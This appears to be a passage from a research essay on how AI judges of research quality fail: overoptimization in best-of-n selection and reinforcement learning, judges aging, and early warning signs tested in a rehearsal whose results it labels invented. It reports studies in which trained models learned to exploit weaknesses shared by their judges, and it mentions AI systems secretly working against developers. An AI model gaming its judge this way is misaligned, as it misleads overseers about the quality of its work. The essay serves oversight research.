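A team that knew the error variance on open questions could correct the score of 5.6 by multiplying it by one fifth, which gives the correct expected quality of 1.1. But the team can measure the variance only on checkable questions, where it is 1, so it would multiply by one half and expect a quality of 2.8. The team might notice that scores are more spread out on open questions, with a standard deviation of 2.24 instead of 1.41, but this would also happen if the open proposals really differed more in quality. Averaging the scores of several judges would reduce only the part of the error that the judges don't share.

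### When more selection makes the result worse

In this simple model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so more candidates never hurt. Gao and colleagues found that adding candidates can lower quality in practice. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion, which made the "true" score easy to measure. They trained smaller reward models on this model's choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model. In both cases, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and later fell, an effect they call overoptimization.

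Two formulas fit the change in the true score, R:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from what the language model originally produced. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Both α and β depend on the judge, and a larger β makes the true score fall sooner. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

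For best of n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. It doesn't return to its starting value until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. Selection therefore rarely goes far past the peak. Training can go much further, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. However, the same value of d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods. Training had to move further before the true score fell.

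Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Optimization causes this failure of transfer by producing unfamiliar text.

More recent work examines when the fall happens. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the outcome depends on how accurate the judge is at the very top of its range. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates whose score is higher than a share u of all scores. The expected quality of the best of N is then

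V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

As the number of candidates grows, the winner almost always comes from near the top of the judge's score distribution. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1 percent about half the time. A judge could be accurate on the other 99 percent and still choose badly, and its average accuracy would hardly show the problem.

The distribution of a judge's errors matters as well as their size. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, adding candidates keeps helping, as in the example above. If large errors are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution, as with the Laplace distribution, the gains level off, but the winner is still better than a random choice. The winner eventually becomes no better than a random choice only if extreme errors are much more common, as with heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto,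 because the highest scores then have almost no relation to quality.

Choosing the proposal with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random if the judge makes larger errors on weak work. Suppose 90 proposals have quality 1, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 10 have quality 0 but are ambitious and hard to assess, so the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. One of these weak proposals will get the highest score about nine times in ten, while a random choice would pick one only one time in ten.

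Gui and colleagues found few such failures in public data on questions with known answers, and all of them were in code generation. But those data had only 32 answers per question, so they can't show what would happen with hundreds. In a separate test with 256 answers per question, the researchers gave reward models the answers to mathematics problems without the problems themselves. For one model, the best number of answers to choose from fell from 64 to 4, and choosing among all 256 lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points from its peak. The drop was no longer statistically significant when they kept a masked question in the input, so the unfamiliar format may have done more harm than the missing information.

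This makes their check hard to use on open questions. It can show what number of candidates is safe, but it needs known outcomes for the top-scoring ones. A number that is safe for checkable questions may also be too high for open ones.

More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The largest true gain that each one could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also gives an upper limit:

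gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the team allows, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to the question. For an open question, p may be very small. If p falls from 1 to one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support no larger gain than 300 did when p was 1, and optimizing harder can't make up for the missing information.

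*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, choosing from more candidate actions also favours overrated ones. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring candidate, choosing at random with better odds for higher scores gave only a modest improvement.

### When the judge supplies the reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can return only what the original model already writes. If one proposal in 10,000 exploits a weakness in the judge, a batch of 100 will contain such a proposal about 1 percent of the time. Training removes this protection, because a model that receives a high reward for one such proposal becomes more likely to write others. Eventually, most of its proposals may exploit the weakness.

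Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general chatbot requests, many of which have no single right answer. A large language model, the reference judge, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges were trained to reproduce its scores, and their own scores then became the reward for training three small chat models. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others scored immediately.

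When the training judge scored immediately, the scores it gave approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the best reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses both judges shared, not to write better answers. One of the trained models also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

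Testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have predicted the effects of training against them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that scored immediately from a checklist reached 89.7 with the reference judge, and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. Training against the first judge lowered the reference judge's scores and training against the reasoning judge raised them, but neither produced better answers. A team that relied on the reference judge for a warning would have seen one only in the first case.

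### The idea generator trained on Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues have already used a research-quality judge as a reward. They trained a model to propose follow-up ideas to highly cited papers, using rewards from the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, which they had trained on citations. For each paper, the model wrote several ideas and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

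Three general-purpose language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The larger of two trained generators won 81.5 percent of 200 comparisons and 83.0 percent of another 200 that started from papers published after its training period.

The result shows that a judge trained on citations can teach a generator to write ideas that other language models prefer. The citation training mattered, because the win rates were only 73.0 and 70.5 percent when an untrained version of the judge supplied the reward. But the untrained version still produced most of the gain over 50 percent, so much of the improvement came from preferences the judge had before the citation training.

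The result doesn't show that the ideas are better research. Nobody carried any of them out, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Like the judge, the evaluators were language models predicting an idea's potential impact, so they may have shared its errors. When Si and colleagues had people carry out machine-written ideas, the ideas lost the lead that reviewers had given them beforehand. The chatbot experiment also shows that a trained model can win over several judges without improving, and the idea generator's win rate can't rule out that the same thing happened here.

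Carrying out the ideas would be a better test, but researchers would need about 100 pairs of finished projects to distinguish a true win rate of 60 percent from an even split. That would take more than 20,000 hours of work if each project took as long as Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas did.

Having people evaluate research plans is a compromise that costs less than carrying the plans out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans for people to refine before use. A copy of the model without this training graded each plan against a checklist drawn from a published paper. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 percent of research goals. This is better evidence than a vote among language models, but again nobody carried out the plans. *PaperGym* (2026) also trains a plan generator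 on checklist scores. An open question has no finished paper to draw such a checklist from.

In early runs, Goel and colleagues saw the plans become much longer. A longer plan is more likely to cover every item on the checklist, and language models tend to favour long texts anyway. The researchers then penalised plans that exceeded a length limit, which they could do because length is easy to measure. A tendency to choose familiar methods would be much harder to notice or limit.

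### How judges age

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the models whose work it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model, using answers from older, weaker models. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved about twice as many of the problems.

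All nine combinations of base model and training method did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on the newer models' answers. Some of this drop may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them, so outdated training data was part of the cause. These judges also did nearly as well on older answers as judges trained on those, and sometimes better.

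An open question is always one the judge hasn't seen, and unseen questions were often a bigger problem for judges than new models. Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on answers to unseen problems than on fresh answers to familiar ones in nearly every case, by as much as 10.2 points.

Retraining repaired some of the damage because the researchers knew which of the newer answers were correct. For open questions, nobody does.

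A judge becomes outdated faster during reinforcement learning, because training keeps changing the model that writes the proposals. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the judge on fresh human labels k times during a run would raise the final true score by βd log k, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one, and β is a fitted coefficient. On open questions, the people who provide those labels may share the judge's errors.

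### The deadline for each use

When the judge advises a reviewer, a warning sign has to appear before the reviewer decides, which may be days or weeks after the judge scores the proposal. A late sign still has some value, because the team can reopen earlier decisions if it has kept the proposals.

When a judge selects which proposal to carry out, the team needs to catch its errors before committing money or people to the winner. Scoring 100 proposals may take minutes, but carrying one out can take months, so spending a few days checking the winner first adds little delay. That check has to rely on the proposals and their scores, because the winner has no results yet. Even the eventual results reveal only part of the damage, because nobody carries out the 99 rejected proposals and the team never learns whether one of them was better.

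When the judge supplies the reward, the team has to catch its errors before higher scores stop meaning better work, and it can't see directly when that happens. Liu and colleagues trained their chat models for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. With reasoning judges, the reference score rose slowly at first, then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, or roughly 70 to 100 hours. A week-long check would have finished after the run ended. A check before training wouldn't have been enough, because the model hadn't yet learned to write the outputs that misled the judges. The team has to check new outputs every few hours and keep earlier versions of the model, so that it can go back to one from before the scores became misleading.

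## Which signs can be detected in time

A warning sign is useful only if the team can detect it before the judge's errors do damage. The time between detection and damage is the sign's lead time, which depends on the sign and on whether the judge advises people, selects proposals or supplies the reward in training.

| | Persuasive wording | Surface features | Disagreement | Late calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
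| Data needed | Edited copies of proposals, no answers | Matched pairs without answers, or checkable pairs with answers | Several separately trained judges and a baseline from checkable questions | Locked verdicts with confidence levels, then the answers |
| Earliest reading | Before deployment | Before deployment | When the judges score the first open questions | After the wait, often a year or more |
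| Usual false alarm | The edit also made the proposal clearer | The feature is real evidence, or the unsupported pairs are harder | The evidence is evenly balanced | The late questions are harder |
| What it misses | Flaws nobody thinks to plant | Features nobody thinks to test | Errors all the judges share | Questions that never resolve |
| Lead time for advice | Weeks | Weeks | Days | None |
| Lead time for selection | Weeks | Weeks | Days, if the team waits before committing money | None |
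| Lead time for reward | Hours, if the team repeats the test during training | Hours, if the team repeats the test during training | Hours, if a whole panel scores new outputs | None |

*Lead times are for decisions that rest on the judge's current verdicts.*

The team can run the wording test early because it makes its own data. Suppose it takes 200 proposals and writes three altered copies of each: one with bolder wording, one with a fatal error, and one with both. At five minutes per copy, checking all 600 by hand takes 50 hours, so the team can finish well before anyone relies on the judge. People have to check the copies because most false alarms come from edits that change more than the tone.

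Fifty hours is too long during reinforcement learning, when scores can become misleading within three or four days, so a program would have to make the edits and run the test on new outputs. Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and the team runs one every six hours for 120 hours, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The team could wait for two alarms in a row, but that would delay its response by another six hours.

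Tests for surface features can start just as early. The subset test needs known answers, so on open questions the team can only compare matched pairs and count how often the judge favours a feature.

A panel of judges can score a set of open questions in minutes, but the table gives days because the baseline takes longer. Experts have to rate how contentious each question is before the team can tell a hard question from a failing judge. During training, scoring with a panel of five also takes five times as much compute as scoring with one judge.

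Late answers arrive after the reviewer has decided and the training run has ended. If developers replace the judge every six months, an answer that takes two years to arrive tests a judge that is four versions old. Late answers are still worth collecting because they can expose an error that every judge shares. They can also help the team decide how far to trust later judges, if those resemble the old one.

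### The nearest thing to a head-to-head comparison

No study appears to have compared the four signs on the same research-quality judges. The nearest comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers classifiers, mostly of images. It used 1,444 trained classifiers and 29 datasets to test ten ways of predicting a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data without the correct labels.

Three of the ten methods resemble the signs. One uses agreement between classifiers. Another measures invariance, meaning how often a classifier keeps its answer after small changes to the picture, which is close to a matched-pair test. The third counts the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on familiar data. It is similar to the calibration sign but can be used before the correct answers are known.

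The table shows how well each method ranked the classifiers. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put them in order of their true accuracy, and a negative value means it tended to reverse that order.

| Unfamiliar data | Agreement | Invariance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially degraded pictures (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| New picture styles (OfficeHome) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
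| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, confidence on 19, and invariance on 15 of the 27 where it was tested. The researchers didn't test invariance on the two text datasets because it is less obvious how to make small changes to text. A team that wants matched pairs of research proposals has the same difficulty.

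The last row of the table is the closest to a judge that relies on a surface feature. Most blond people in the training pictures were women, so the classifiers learned to connect blond hair with being female. They then labelled blond men as not blond with high confidence. All three methods failed on this dataset and on the two others built around such misleading links. The methods worked much better when the researchers compared categories without a strong misleading link.

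The methods also often failed on the same datasets. On the 27 datasets where all three ran, agreement fell short on 9, confidence on 10 and invariance on 12. All three fell short on 7, compared with about 1.5 expected if the failures had been independent (27 × 9/27 × 10/27 × 12/27). If judges of research behave like these classifiers, a team that checks several signs at once gets less protection than the signs' separate records suggest.

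Forecasting offers a precedent closer to research judgement. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other, which can be checked without knowing the answers. For example, a forecaster that gives a method a 50 percent chance of publication, and a 40 percent chance of replication if published, should put the chance of both at 20 percent. Results on checks of conditional probabilities like these correlated strongly with the forecasters' later Brier scores, and combining several kinds of check seemed to strengthen the correlation.

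An early measurement can predict which forecasters will make more errors later. This helps a team choose the better of two forecasters, but it doesn't show whether either one gets worse on unfamiliar questions.

### A rehearsal with questions that were open in 2024

A team could compare the signs on real research by taking a judge with no information from after some past date, computing the signs on questions that were open then, and checking whether they predicted the errors that later answers exposed. The design below shows what this would involve. All the results in it are invented.

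The team trains twelve judges, one for each combination of four open models and three kinds of label (experimental results, citations and journal tiers). The models were all released by 30 June 2024, and the team trains the judges only on work published by that date. It uses downloaded models so that it can be sure nobody has updated them since. It trains each judge five times to measure disagreement.

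People who read only documents from before that date then collect 8,000 questions on ten topics. Each question is about which of two approaches to a problem will work better, and nobody knew the answer at the time. They have to collect the questions before anyone looks for answers, or the set will leave out every question that is still open. The team computes the early signs, sets the alarm thresholds and locks both.

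A separate group looks up the answers. Suppose 1,000 questions had an answer by 30 June 2025 and another 2,000 by 30 June 2026, while 5,000 remain open. The team also needs 2,000 questions that were answered quickly, between July and September 2024, like those in the training data. The largest groups of answered questions are slightly bigger than Wen and colleagues' set of 1,585 test pairs, so collecting this many is demanding but not unreasonable.

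Each combination of a judge and a topic is one case, which gives 120 cases. Transfer counts as failed in a case if the judge's accuracy on the 200 two-year questions is at least 10 points below its accuracy on the 200 quick ones. A drop from 80 to 70 percent would be 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone wouldn't often produce it.

The same answers could determine both late calibration and the error it is meant to predict. The team therefore computes late calibration from the one-year answers and uses the two-year answers to identify errors.

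| Sign | Alarm threshold | Alarms in 40 failed cases | Alarms in 80 sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wording | Bold wording adds at least 0.3 points more on open questions than on quick ones | 20 | 8 |
| Surface features | Preference for one of three chosen features shifts by at least 15 points | 24 | 16 |
| Disagreement | At least 10 points above the baseline for equally contentious questions | 28 | 24 |
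| Late calibration | Overconfidence on one-year questions at least 10 points above that on quick ones | 32 | 12 |

The hit rate is the share of failed cases with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases with one. Wording has a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, while disagreement has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. Fixing the thresholds in advance matters because a team that tried twenty after seeing the errors could make even a useless sign look good.

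The 120 cases aren't independent, because each judge appears in ten of them and each topic in twelve. If they carry as much information as 30 independent cases, including 10 failures, the 40-point gap between the wording sign's two rates is about 2.3 standard errors. That would be reasonable evidence that the sign works, but it wouldn't show whether wording is a better sign than disagreement, which has the same gap.

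Judges built on 2024 models are also weaker than current ones. More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the rehearsal probably makes disagreement between judges look like a better warning sign than it would be with current models. A team could repeat the rehearsal with later models, but each later starting date leaves less time for the questions to be answered.

### Test beds from the Security Institute and others

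The rehearsal adapts an idea from Bowkis and colleagues, who needed tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. They suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, or work that an expert can check but a novice can't. Weaker models with earlier cutoffs are useful for the first kind of task because more research has been completed since then.

They proposed these test beds for experiments on training and oversight, but both would also work for testing warning signs. In the expert-and-novice version, a team might train a judge on software engineers' verdicts about proofs in number theory. The team would compute the signs without any expert's opinion, then ask number theorists which verdicts were wrong. It would get answers in days instead of years, and it could choose a subject where experts rarely disagree.

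This test bed is fast, but it differs from an open question because somebody else has the knowledge that the engineers lack. A judge of proofs may have read the experts' textbooks, so it could do well despite poor training labels, but it has no such textbook for the honesty test. The test bed is best for quickly ruling out signs that don't work. A sign that passes should still go through the slower rehearsal.

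Joshua Clymer, who has also written about handing safety work to AI, has suggested using alignment research itself as the test. Developers would hold out the field's work from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it AI agents could rediscover. The equivalent test for a judge is to rank the research directions that were available in 2020. This is closer to the intended use than number theory is, but later models have been trained on the held-out work. Somebody would have to train a model on older data or use a very old one.

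Ryan Greenblatt also recommends early data cutoffs in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). To avoid the leakage, he suggests testing an up-to-date judge on unpublished conceptual research, which a current model can't have read. Some organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, have such research. There is probably little of it, though, and the judge would be scored against the organisations' own conclusions, which may be wrong.

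Greenblatt also considers what developers would need before they let AI systems do nearly all safety research and make strategic decisions. The systems must not be secretly working against the developers, which he treats as a separate problem. They must also try hard, and be competent, on confusing work that nobody can check. He proposes a target of judgement that rivals that of the best human safety researchers and stays reliable through the equivalent of years of work. A team that uses a judge to pick proposals faces a smaller version of this problem, since it relies on the judge in the one area where it can't check the results.

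Greenblatt argues that testing therefore has to establish how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He would vary the quality of supervision and the length of the supervised tasks, then see how behaviour changes as the gap to the test tasks widens. A team could do this with judges by training one on experiments that took a month, another on those that took up to six months, and a third on those that took up to a year, then testing all three on the two-year questions. If the errors and a warning sign both increase with the gap, the team has some reason to trust that sign beyond the range it tested.

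He also warns about overfitting to tests. A team that retrains its judge after every alarm, until the alarms stop, may end up with a judge that still fails in ways the tests don't detect. He proposes keeping a second set of tests, as different as possible from those used in development, and checking whether the judge improves on those too. He expects such testing to help developers improve a system but not to provide high assurance, and thinks it would go badly if they had only a few months.

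### When the signs themselves fail to transfer

All these tests use questions that somebody eventually answered. The 3,000 questions that resolved by June 2026 probably did so because an experiment could settle them, while many of the other 5,000 are still open because nobody knows what would count as an answer. A sign might predict the judge's errors well on the first kind of question but poorly on the second, which is the same failure the team is trying to detect in the judge.

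Earlier studies of methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy relied heavily on artificially degraded pictures, on which most of the methods do well. Yu and colleagues found that the same methods often failed when the data had changed for natural reasons, such as a new hospital or camera location. Degraded pictures were convenient for testing these methods, much as resolved questions are for testing a judge.

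The accepted answers may also be wrong. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that at least some empirical alignment studies don't measure what their authors think they measure, though the commenter can't say which. If the field has accepted a test that doesn't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty, a judge that makes the same mistake would be scored as correct. If the warning signs flagged that judge, the rehearsal would record a false alarm, and the team might raise the threshold on a sign that had worked.

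Some warning signs don't depend on how a question turns out, which partly answers the objection that signs tested on resolved questions may not work on open ones. For example, a judge that misses a planted error has failed whether or not the question is open. The objection is much stronger when no warning sign appears, because the team can't assume that a sign that detected 70 percent of failures on resolved questions would detect the same share on open ones.

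The rehearsal can measure part of the difference. Early signs need no answers, so the team can compute them on the 5,000 unresolved questions as well. It can also look at which kinds of question resolved, and adjust the hit rates for the mix that didn't. Suppose 30 of the 40 failed cases were in topics where experiments usually settle matters, and disagreement raised an alarm in 24 of them. In the other 10, where the questions were mostly conceptual, it raised 4. The overall hit rate is 70 percent. If three-quarters of the unresolved questions are conceptual, a better estimate for them is

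0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent

This assumes that conceptual questions that were resolved are representative of those that weren't. The 40 percent also comes from only ten cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

The team can also compare questions by how long they took to resolve. If a sign's hit rate is 70 percent on questions that took six months, 69 percent on those that took a year and 70 percent on those that took two, the team has some reason to expect a similar rate on questions that take three. If the rates are 80, 70 and 60 percent, the team should expect less than 60 percent on today's open questions. Either trend is only weak evidence about a question that may never resolve.

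These replies are enough to justify the rehearsal. It gives the team a rough hit rate instead of a guess for questions that resemble slow but answerable ones. Other questions, which may include whether a test measures honesty, don't resemble any that have been settled, and I think the team should treat the measured hit rate as an upper limit for those.

### Combining the signs

A team has to decide what to do when only some signs raise an alarm. With the invented rates above, and assuming for now that the three early signs are independent, it could choose between two simple rules.

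| Rule | Failed cases caught | Sound cases with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 94 percent | 50 percent |
| Act only if all three signs raise an alarm | 21 percent | 0.6 percent |

The better rule depends on how much the team loses by acting on a false alarm. When the judge selects one proposal from 100, acting may mean having two people spend a day checking the winner before the team commits months of work, so it makes sense to act on any alarm even though half would be false. The team should have more evidence before rejecting the judge altogether. During training, the team could pause the run after one alarm and go back to an earlier version of the model only if another sign confirms it.

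Combining signs helps less when they miss the same failures. In the invented rehearsal, if the three early signs were independent, all three would be absent in 2.4 of the 40 failed cases (40 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) and in 40.3 of the 80 sound ones, so about 6 percent of the cases with none of the signs would be failures.

Now suppose that 12 of the 40 failures come from an error that all the judges learned from their labels, and that the signs raise alarms for these no more often than for sound judges. Each sign's overall hit rate is the same as before, so the signs must catch more of the other 28 failures. No sign raises an alarm in about 6 of the 40 failed cases, and about 14 percent of all cases without an alarm are failures. More signs of the same kind wouldn't lower that percentage much, because they would remove shared-error failures and sound cases at the same rate. It could never fall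 below 12 in 92, or 13 percent.

The rehearsal would reveal this overlap, since the team could count the failures that triggered none of the signs. The team could then look for what those failures had in common and build a new matched pair or planted error based on it. But the rehearsal can find only errors that the field has since discovered, because the answer key also contains any mistake that everyone still makes.

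If the honesty test's flaw is a mistake of this kind, all the judges can give the test an 8 without any of the early signs appearing. Late calibration might reveal the flaw, but until then the team needs evidence that doesn't come from the same labels. The team could train one model to hide facts that it demonstrably knows, train another that never learned those facts, and see whether the honesty test can tell them apart.
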